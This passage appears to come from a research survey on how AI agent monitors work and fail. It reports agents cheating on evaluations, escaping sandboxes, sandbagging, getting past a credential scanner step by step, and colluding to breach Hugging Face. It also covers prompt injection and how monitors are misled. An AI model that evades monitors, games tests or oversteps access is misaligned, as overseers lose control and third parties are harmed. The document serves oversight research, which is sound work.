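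*Paranoid Monitors* also hints at the problem. For one kind of violation, the first model sometimes recorded the facts so neutrally that the second gave the run a lower suspicion score. Caldwell and colleagues' *ScopeJudge* can't isolate the effect of summaries, because its view with complete tool outputs also added the agent's reasoning. There is still little evidence on how many bad runs a monitor misses because a summary left out the telling detail.

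When a second-stage summary suggests a violation, Anthropic's reviewers read the original interactions it cites, along with a random sample of others. The random sample gives them a chance to find something the summary omitted, but only for users whose summaries already looked suspicious.

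## Two deployed monitors for coding agents that read different parts of the record

Developers may also cut a record for reasons other than length and cost. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor that judges commands without reading what the agent wrote or what its tools returned, because Anthropic thinks that text could mislead the monitor. OpenAI gives the monitor of its own coding agents the full record, including the chain of thought. The monitors do different jobs, which explains much of the difference in what they read.

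### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

OpenAI first monitored its employees' use of Codex and many training runs for signs of misaligned behaviour. With GPT-6 Astra, it extended this to every internal run where the model uses tools, including tests and training. In September 2026 it added a similar monitor for customers' runs. The monitor reads the inputs, chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. When it finds something serious, it pages people who can stop the work. By then the agent has usually acted, since a monitor can't read a tool's output until the tool has run.

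The monitor gives each problem a category and a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one simulated case, a user asked Astra why notifications were arriving twice, and the agent took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a wider misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, every level-4 flag so far has been a false alarm.

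OpenAI's description of the monitor doesn't include a miss rate or a false alarm rate, but a simulation gives a rough upper limit on false alarms. OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra regenerate it with simulated tools. The monitor flagged 34 of these runs at level 3 or above. Even if all 34 flags were wrong, the false alarm rate at that level would be about 0.06%, assuming that nearly all the runs contained nothing serious. The simulation doesn't give a limit on misses, because nobody knows how many of the other runs contained something serious. The monitor also flagged 13.62% of the runs at level 1 or 2, or about 7,400 runs, which is more than most teams could read.

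OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company wants to judge whole runs. During internal use, a model trained to work for very long periods repeatedly got around its restrictions, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one case, a scanner blocked the agent from using a login credential, and the agent got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. In both its reasoning and its comments to the user, the agent stated what it was doing.

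OpenAI then built a monitor that follows such a run in real time. It can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. OpenAI doesn't say whether this monitor reads the chain of thought. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It gives no counts, and its severity rating is debatable. One miss was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

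### Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask its users before running most commands, and they approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who approve almost everything tend to stop reading the requests. In auto mode, Anthropic's monitor, a second model called the classifier, decides instead of the user whether an action can run.

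The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent wrote, including the descriptions it attaches to its tool calls, and all tool outputs. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, confirms this but adds that the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, and doesn't get read-only lookups such as file searches. This applies to the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now make the check instead.

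Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because users can review the edits later in the project's version history. The classifier gets the riskier remainder, mainly shell commands and network requests, and judges them in two stages:

1. It gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt.
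2. If that verdict is to block, it looks at the same input again and reasons before deciding.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

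| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage would have stopped. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure and also the least certain, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The test includes only actions that an employee refused or that Anthropic found later, so it leaves out any harmful actions that nobody noticed.

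In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but overestimated what the user had authorized. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the agent would decide to overwrite the project's history, which the user had never mentioned. Showing the classifier more of the record might not have prevented these misses, because it already had the user's words and misjudged what they permitted.

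The 0.4% false alarm rate is per action, so false alarms add up over a session, as they do when a monitor scores a run in chunks. If false alarms were independent, a session with 200 such tool calls would have a 55% chance of at least one, but each usually leads to only one retry.

The classifier blocks far more dangerous commands than human reviewers do, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but that probably doesn't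 explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

### Persuasive explanations and planted instructions

Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action, a problem that also appeared in the sabotage tests. Tool outputs carry a different risk because outsiders can write them. A web page or downloaded file may contain instructions that somebody planted for an AI agent to obey, an attack known as prompt injection. The monitor is also a language model, so if it reads the same page, it may obey the planted text or accept it as a good reason for the agent's next step.

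In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secret settings to an outside address "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier isn't given the file, but it can still block the command because the command would send secrets to an address that the user didn't mention.

The agent still has to read the file, so Anthropic separately scans tool outputs before the agent gets them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like planted instructions. A successful attack would have to get past this scan, mislead the agent, and produce a command that looks like something the user wanted.

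Anthropic also tried showing the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs, which made it worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. But it reports only the combined effect of the two additions, so we can't tell whether the messages or the outputs caused the decline. The test also consisted of overeager actions, so it provides little evidence about planted instructions.

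When the classifier was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without the user's request, most of the monitors tested by Caldwell and colleagues made the opposite mistake and let nearly everything through. Both results are what one would expect from a monitor that has no information about what the user permitted and falls back on a general tendency to block or to allow.

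A user message is good evidence of permission only if the user wrote it. When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, its instruction appears as the user message in the second agent's record, so everything in the instruction looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the instruction with what the real user wrote. It checks again when the second agent finishes, in case planted text misled that agent.

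### A deletion that looks like what the user asked for

Suppose a user writes, "Check that last night's backup worked, then delete the exports folder." The agent runs the check, and the tool returns "Backup failed: 0 of 3,112 files copied." The agent then deletes the folder, which held the only copy of the files.

Anthropic's classifier would receive the request, the deletion command and perhaps the command that ran the check. By default, it blocks actions that permanently destroy files that existed before the session. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, users can clear most such blocks by describing the exact action, and this user named the folder. Nothing the classifier receives suggests a problem.

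If the backup had worked, the classifier would have received the same input, so it can only allow the deletion in both cases or block it in both. Anthropic leans towards blocking when a user sets a condition such as "wait until I review before deploying". The agent's view that the condition has been met doesn't lift the block.

A monitor that reads tool outputs before each action could stop this deletion and allow the other without seeing the chain of thought. The reasoning might also show whether the agent misread the error or decided that the disk space mattered more, which a developer would want to know. A monitor that reads the whole record after the deletion would have all the evidence, but too late to save the files.

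### Giving some of the outputs back

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the facts it was missing. Before a command that could destroy unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code itself checks for such changes and shows the classifier the result, according to Anthropic. A company can also have its own software attach notes to tool results for the classifier to read. In the backup example, the software could add a note that the backup had failed, which would give the classifier the decisive fact without it reading the rest of the tool's output. But somebody has to foresee which facts will matter.

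There is some evidence that such facts help. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, including the state of the code repository, whether it was public, and new rules on handling data. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The new rules may account for part of the improvement.

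OpenAI also deployed a second monitor, Auto-review, which approves or refuses actions by Codex before they run. It reviews only actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets a shortened record that includes relevant tool outputs and the messages the agent showed the user, but not the hidden chain of thought. It can also look up missing facts, although it rarely does.

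| Monitor | User's messages | Agent's visible messages | Chain of thought | Tool calls | Tool outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Codex Auto-review | Yes | Yes | No | Relevant ones | Relevant ones |
| Claude Code classifier | Yes | No | No | All but read-only lookups | Only selected facts |

Auto-review reads tool outputs, but it still seems able to catch harmful actions prompted by planted instructions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it refused 99.3% of the harmful actions in synthetic prompt-injection cases involving untrusted code, stolen secrets or uploads to outside addresses. The figure falls to 90.2% when they include other kinds of harm, such as deleting or altering data, though they thought many of those misses weren't serious.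 They don't specify whether the planted text aimed to fool the reviewer as well as the agent, which would be a harder test. In their own attack exercises, they did find cases where someone could mislead Auto-review into approving a command.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, and Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of 52 real ones. The tests and the models differ, so these figures don't show which view of the record is better. The false alarm rates were also measured on different bases. Auto-review refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since the staff may have approved dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers readily did.

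Anthropic also commissioned a direct comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap comes from differences between the agents, not from hiding tool outputs from the monitor. With permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded (about two in 2,160), so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access to the machine, 19.03% of attacks succeeded. Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented more than two-thirds of those successes, even though the reviewer could read tool outputs.

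### Stopping an action and judging a run

A monitor that approves actions needs to know what the user permitted and what the command will do, and the agent's motive matters much less. If a command would send passwords to a stranger, the monitor should block it whether the agent was careless, too eager or influenced by planted text. The chain of thought therefore adds little and could mislead the monitor. OpenAI leaves it out of Auto-review too, even though the company's internal monitor reads it.

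It is harder to decide whether a monitor should see tool outputs. Leaving them out makes sense when an agent reads many pages written by strangers and the user's request usually determines what the agent may do. Including them is worth the risk when permission depends on something the agent learns during the run, such as whether a backup worked. If developers can predict which facts will matter, having trusted software look up those facts is better than either option.

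A monitor that looks for cheating, deception or deliberate underperformance has to judge actions that neither approval system may examine. The agent in the billing example changed one number in a test file in the project folder. Claude Code allows such edits without sending them to the classifier, and Codex makes them inside the sandbox without sending them to Auto-review. A monitor with the full record would have the evidence to flag the edit, though probably only afterwards, when a developer could still easily undo it.

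Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review for protection from a scheming agent, which could make a harmful request look innocent or cause harm inside the sandbox. They recommend monitoring the chain of thought as well. Anthropic also considers the two methods complementary, since an agent that conceals its intentions may still attempt an action that breaks a rule. OpenAI's monitor for very long runs combines parts of both. It judges the run as a whole but can pause it, so it may prevent the next harmful step even when it is too late to stop the one it detected.

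## British government tests in which reasoning was missing or misled the monitor

Reading the chain of thought helps only if the agent writes down something relevant and the monitor interprets it correctly. In several of AISI's 2026 tests, one of these conditions failed. Some agents cheated without writing anything about it. In another test, the monitor missed far more violations when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as the record of its actions.

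### Cheating that the reasoning didn't mention

AISI measures hacking ability by hiding a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system and asking a model to find it. The model may attack that system, but only within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model in the study sometimes broke the rules without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines outside the task, including the one they were running on, or probed the test software for the answer.

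The monitor was a language model that read each run's reasoning and actions and labelled the whole run and its individual actions. AISI ran each of five models 475 times, and the monitor found attempted cheating in 37 to 67 runs per model (7.8% to 14.1%). AISI had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and had tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. It treats these rates as lower bounds because it expects the monitor still missed some cases.

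In many of the flagged runs, the agent wrote nothing about the offending step. Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If those percentages are based on 37 to 67 runs, the 40% figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 16 percentage points.

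Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for many of its actions because it uses adaptive reasoning, which means that it decides before each action how much to write, if anything. A missing trace is therefore poor evidence that an agent is concealing something. However, a monitor that saw only the reasoning would have had nothing to read at the step where most of Opus 4.7's cheating happened.

The true share of cheating without relevant reasoning is probably higher than these figures, because the monitor also read the reasoning, so cheating that the agent discussed would have been easier to detect. Suppose agents cheat 100 times and discuss it in 50 of those cases. If the monitor catches 45 of the discussed cases and 30 of the others, undiscussed cheating makes up 40% of detected cases but 50% of all cases.

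AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. The monitor probably had less information about those two models, so their cheating rates may miss more cases than the other models' rates.

Agents that did write about the rules didn't always follow them. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway. GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern in a later AISI test, described in its system card. The agent worked on difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that in a subset of runs, chosen because violations were more likely, Astra always considered what the task permitted but still often attacked targets it didn't permit. A monitor that treated careful discussion of the rules as a sign of compliance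 would have missed these violations.

When asked afterwards, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was permitted, and AISI thinks they may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

A security alert revealed one cheating attempt instead. AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the agent wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The ordinary security software that raises such alerts doesn't depend on what the agent writes, but it can only detect actions that touch the systems it protects.

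Reasoning can still help a monitor. In AISI's tests of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotaging about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and its outputs were significantly more likely to be misleading when compared with its reasoning. In those runs, a monitor that also read the chain of thought would have done better than one that relied only on what the model told the user.

### Reasoning that got lost on the way

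Sometimes the agent writes its reasoning but the monitor doesn't receive it. AISI planned to use reasoning summaries to monitor Astra during hacking tests, but in AISI's long simulated runs, OpenAI's interface omitted up to 80% of the summaries. AISI warned that the same failure in deployment could undermine monitoring.

In such a run, a monitor might treat a missing summary as a step without reasoning and conclude that the agent had nothing to explain. Or it might treat every gap as suspicious, which would flag most long runs. The software could at least label each gap as "the agent wrote nothing" or "the summary is missing", so that the monitor can distinguish the two cases.

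In AISI's security incident of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source software project during a test. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* says that at one point the model summarizing Mythos 5's reasoning apparently refused to do so. Instead of a summary, it wrote that it couldn't help because the text described planning social engineering and getting around security measures.

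The refusal left out details that an investigator would want, such as whom the agent planned to deceive, but it was more alarming than many accurate summaries would have been. A monitor could have raised an alarm just by recognizing it as a refusal, but would have missed the clearest warning in the run if it had skipped the refusal as an error message.

Astra's raw reasoning posed a milder problem. AISI could generally understand it, but it was more compressed than the reasoning of earlier OpenAI models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI expects that some of these phrases would make sense to a reader with the right context. AISI also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes harder to read later in a run of many steps.

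### How much a model can work out without writing

AISI has measured how hard a task must be before a model needs written reasoning to solve it. It gives a model competition mathematics problems and requires an immediate answer, so the model has to do all its reasoning internally. AISI reports the result as a "time horizon", based on how long a strong student would need for the problems that the model gets right half the time.

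In September 2026, AISI put the horizon at 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, gives about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models tested before it, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The increase is roughly ninefold in the September figures and roughly sevenfold in the December ones.

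Yong and colleagues cite an estimate that such horizons have roughly doubled each year. At that pace, an increase of this size would have taken about three years, but Astra followed Sol within months. Part of the jump may not be real, because AISI says Astra might have seen some of the problems during training. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also do far more than earlier models with written reasoning turned off, including tasks where it had to give a number immediately and couldn't do its working in a tool call or a longer answer. OpenAI doesn't currently plan to let customers turn off written reasoning in Astra.

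The mathematics result doesn't translate directly into a kind of misbehaviour. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, while an agent attacking a computer system has to gather information as it goes, and each tool call leaves a record. But an agent that can think more between tool calls without writing has fewer occasions to state its purpose. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor, and it ran out of time to test the model as an agent.

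OpenAI did test hidden work that is too hard to do without writing. It gave Astra software-engineering jobs, along with mathematics problems to solve as a side task and hide from the monitor. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. It solved some of them, but a full-view monitor detected the mathematics every time. The monitor's instructions were to look for reasoning about an irrelevant mathematics task, a much bigger hint than a deployed monitor would have. Still, the result suggests that Astra cannot hide long reasoning that it needs.

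### Attacks with tool calls and no reasoning

In a simulated attack, by contrast, the agent could act without writing first. OpenAI planted a vulnerable storage server (a honeypot) that the agent had no permission to attack. Astra rarely attacked it unprompted, so OpenAI instructed it to. The reasoning-only monitor then caught every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, Astra wrote much less, and in some successful attacks it wrote nothing. The catch rate fell substantially, even though nobody had asked Astra to evade the monitor.

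A full-view monitor still caught every successful attack, because breaking into the server was plainly incriminating. The missing reasoning therefore affected only the monitor that relied on it. OpenAI's other tests of the same model showed a similar contrast, with one important exception.

| What OpenAI instructed Astra to do | Reasoning-only monitor | Monitor with the full record |
|---|---|---|
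| Attack the planted server | Caught all successful attacks | Caught all successful attacks |
| The same, with Astra told about the monitor | Missed some | Caught all successful attacks |
| Escape a sandbox during a coding job | Missed some, especially at low reasoning effort | Caught all successful escapes |
| Sabotage OpenAI's own systems during a coding job | Missed some, especially at low reasoning effort | Caught nearly all |
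| Fail questions on dangerous knowledge, with orders to evade detection | Caught under 11% | Caught almost none |

The monitor that caught nearly all the sabotage was set to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's production system did less well by a stricter standard, which required it to give the sabotage top priority and page the security team. Astra sometimes avoided triggering that response. In one run, even a specialized full-view monitor passed a change that sent work to an unmonitored system, because Astra had described the change as a permitted test.

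The exception, in the last row, is sandbagging, where a monitor can't make up for missing reasoning by looking at the actions. Astra's accuracy on the questions fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform. The monitor with the full record was the first layer of OpenAI's production system, which wasn't built specifically for sandbagging. It caught almost none of the sandbagging on these questions by either Astra or Sol. It did better on software tasks but caught fewer than half the cases, even when Astra had no instruction to hide the sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

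OpenAI had told Astra to misbehave in all of these tests, so they measure what it can do, not how often it would do it. The honeypot test also gives some evidence of how Astra tends to behave, because it cut its reasoning after only a mention of the monitor. Agents may also recognize that they are being monitored without being told. In a test before the launch of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, 凤凰网 reports.

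### Escapes that an action-only monitor missed

In another test from its December report, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes with different levels of protection. The monitor read only the models' actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The most recent model in the test, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

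These rates leave out runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs, even though AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 36 of every 100 runs in that sandbox were attempts and about 16 ended in an undetected escape.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for estimating what the model could do if someone removed its reluctance or if it decided on its own to escape. The lower figure is closer to how often the test as a whole ended badly. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use, where nobody asks the agent to escape. Leaving out so many runs could also bias the result. If the model tended to refuse the versions of the task that a monitor would most easily have caught, the remaining attempts would make the monitor look worse than it was.

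The 45% isn't the monitor's miss rate, because an undetected escape requires two things to happen:

share of attempts that escape undetected = share that escape × share of escapes the monitor misses

The monitor missed half of the escapes if Mythos 5.2 got out in 90% of its attempts, and nine out of ten if it got out in 50%. An earlier model with a 10% rate of undetected escapes may have been easy to detect, or it may have failed to escape most of the time. The increase in this rate from under 15% to 45% shows that the combination of this monitor and this sandbox has become less safe, but it doesn't by itself show that the monitor has become worse at recognizing an escape.

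The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. Adding obstacles to a sandbox may therefore stop some attempts and force the others to leave more evidence. This fits OpenAI's result that a full-view monitor caught every successful escape in its sandbox test, though the two tests used different agents, sandboxes and monitors. To measure how much the reasoning would have helped AISI's monitor, someone would have to give it the reasoning from the same runs.

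Mythos 5.2 also often suspected that it was being tested. In a separate pre-launch test, it considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its runs. An agent that suspects an evaluation may refuse more often than it otherwise would, or treat an escape as harmless because it believes the environment isn't real. The sandbox figures could therefore be too high or too low for real deployments.

### Why longer runs can be easier to monitor

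Longer hidden tasks should give a monitor more to detect if complex escapes do. In November 2026, Yong and colleagues found this when they gave the open model Kimi-K2.6 the same reasoning-style training as gpt-oss-20b and tested it in SHADE-Arena. The monitor, GPT-5.5, saw only the main task's instructions and the chain of thought.

When the agent had no instruction to hide its reasoning, the monitor's g-mean² generally rose with the number of steps in the run and came close to a perfect 1.0 in the longer runs. The score was lower when the agent was told to hide its reasoning, mostly in short runs. In one short email task, the agent carried out the side task with a tool call while its reasoning covered only the main task.

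The pattern may arise partly because an agent has more chances to mention the side task over a long run. If it had an independent 5% chance of doing so at each step, it would mention the task at least once in 40% of 10-step runs and 92% of 50-step runs. This may also explain why Astra was harder to catch at low reasoning effort in OpenAI's sandbox test. OpenAI thinks Astra tended to mention its side task by mistake when it wrote more.

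Yang and colleagues found that monitors did worse on longer records, but the steps they added to the records were all harmless, so the two results don't conflict. In the SHADE-Arena runs, the agent took more steps because its tasks required them, so longer records would often contain more evidence as well as more text. Extra steps probably help the monitor when they are part of the misbehaviour and hurt when they make it harder to find.

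Yong and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent completed the side task. Different side tasks take different numbers of steps, so the type of task may explain some of the difference. The ordinary Kimi-K2.6 was easy to monitor at every run length they observed, but most of its successful runs were long.

On short tasks, the monitor's average g-mean² across the tests of the smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.94 to 0.68 after the training in style. It fell to 0.22 when the researchers also told the trained model to hide its reasoning. The training examples contained nothing about evading monitors. A prompt that asked the model to write openly about hidden goals recovered much of the loss on several tests, which suggests that the training hadn't permanently removed the useful information.

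### A monitor that did worse with the reasoning

In an AISI test reported in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the monitor did worse when it read the full chain of thought as well as the actions. It missed 51% of the records that contained a violation, compared with 19% when it saw only the actions.

If both figures come from the same records, the monitor flagged at least 32 of every 100 violations when it saw only the actions but passed them when it also saw the reasoning. The actions therefore already contained the evidence it needed. This is a stronger form of the less-is-more effect in the sabotage tests, because here adding reasoning was enough by itself to make the monitor miss more violations.

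OpenAI doesn't disclose how many records AISI used. If each record counts once and both views covered the same set, the smallest set that gives 19% and 51% after rounding has 37 records, with 7 misses in one view and 19 in the other. Even with so few records, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time in the least favourable case, where the two views had no misses in common. That calculation treats the records as independent, so the result would be much less certain if many of them came from a few similar tasks.

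OpenAI doesn't give a cause either. There are several plausible ones, and more than one may be at work.

The agent may have persuaded the monitor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. The researchers reran simulated versions of AISI's July incident and found that Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that believed the people were simulated would have a reason to pass an attack that it would have flagged from the tool calls.

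GPT-6.2 Astra may be especially likely to write such things. It showed more signs of suspecting a test than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted by the newsletter thezvi. To check this explanation, researchers could remove only the sentences in which the agent justifies its action and have the monitor judge the records again. If the monitor recovered most of the lost detections, persuasion would be the likely cause.

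Milder wording can have a similar effect even when the agent makes no argument. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on impossible coding tasks, the agent often described its workaround as normal code organization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly said it was getting around the constraint. When the reasoning was short, this contributed to Astra's lower score. OpenAI doesn't consider the wording proof of deliberate concealment, and much of the difference in scores came from the monitor's threshold for calling something a hack.

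The extra text may also have lowered the monitor's suspicion scores for innocent and bad runs alike. If AISI kept the same threshold, the monitor would then have raised fewer false alarms as well as catching fewer bad runs, which miss rates alone can't show. But false alarms would have had to fall a great deal to make up for the drop in catch rate from 81% to 49%. By g-mean², the monitor with the reasoning could match the action-only monitor only if the action-only monitor had wrongly flagged about 40% of innocent runs or more. Comparing catch rates after setting each view's threshold to give the same false alarm rate would settle the question.

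Another possible explanation is the length of the reasoning. Chains of thought can be far longer than the tool calls they accompany, which may have made the incriminating command harder to notice. A simple control would replace the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length. If the monitor still missed about half of the violations, the content of the reasoning would have contributed little to the misses.

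The monitor may have used a different standard from AISI's labels. An action can break a rule even if the agent sincerely believed it was allowed, and AISI's July study found models that seemed to misunderstand what counted as cheating. If AISI labelled records by what the agent did, but the monitor was looking for bad intent, an honest mistake would be labelled a violation. The monitor might flag the mistake when it saw only the actions, because it couldn't tell whether the violation was deliberate. After reading the reasoning, it might correctly conclude that the agent meant no harm and be scored as wrong. Someone could check for this by reading the records on which the monitor changed its verdict.

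Finally, the agent and the monitor may have been prone to the same errors. OpenAI limited which models AISI could use, so the monitor may have been closely related to the agent. Models from one developer often have similar training, and might make the same mistakes about what a user has permitted or accept the same excuses. The monitor could then miss a flaw in the agent's reasoning because it would have reasoned the same way.

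A shared blind spot about the actions themselves can't explain the result, since it would have affected the monitor with or without the reasoning. The monitor would have to give the reasoning too much weight. Being related to the monitored model isn't enough to cause that, because OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor GPT-6 Astra and found that seeing the reasoning helped substantially on average. METR also used OpenAI models to monitor GPT-5, and they caught more when they could read its raw reasoning. If shared blind spots are the cause, they must depend on the particular models or the kind of violation.

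The most direct check would test monitors from two developers on agents from the same two developers, with and without the agents' reasoning. If reading the reasoning made each monitor perform worse mainly when the agent came from its own developer, that would support the idea. If both monitors did worse with the more capable agent's reasoning, the cause would more likely be a gap in ability, since Tu and colleagues found that judges of all sizes accepted more answers from a stronger model.

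OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are more reassuring about monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions. The model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, but thezvi notes that monitors with access to both could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts. AISI's result shows that this may not hold for a different monitor or a different kind of violation. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research on a related weakness, where monitoring fails because the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In AISI's test the actions were a good clue, so a developer could have kept most of the detections by scoring the actions separately before showing the monitor the agent's explanation.

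## The Hugging Face break-in: what each investigator could read

Researchers running a controlled test decide what the monitor reads, but investigators of a real incident can use only the records that exist and that their owners will share. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three groups had very different records of the same events.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, where they worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July they got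 into parts of its production systems. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research.

### Hugging Face's traces

Hugging Face had only the traces that the agents left on its own systems. Those traces were enough to detect the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, and describes the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and it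 contained the attack without knowing the motive.

By late July, Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, concluded that the agent was exploring cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reports. His evidence was that every destructive cloud command it sent included a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out.

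The commands are good evidence that the agent avoided damage, but they don't show why. It may have had ethical reservations, or it may just have been checking what its stolen credentials allowed. Hugging Face had no access to the agents' chains of thought, where METR later found one agent writing that it should hold back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risks. That agent still kept using the stolen credentials.

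### OpenAI's full record

OpenAI held the agents' reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, along with its own network logs, but it was slow to connect them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting internet access it shouldn't have had.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't have to stop.
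- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, and security tests resumed two days later.

The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and announced this on 21 July. Hugging Face had shut the agents out more than a week before the announcement.

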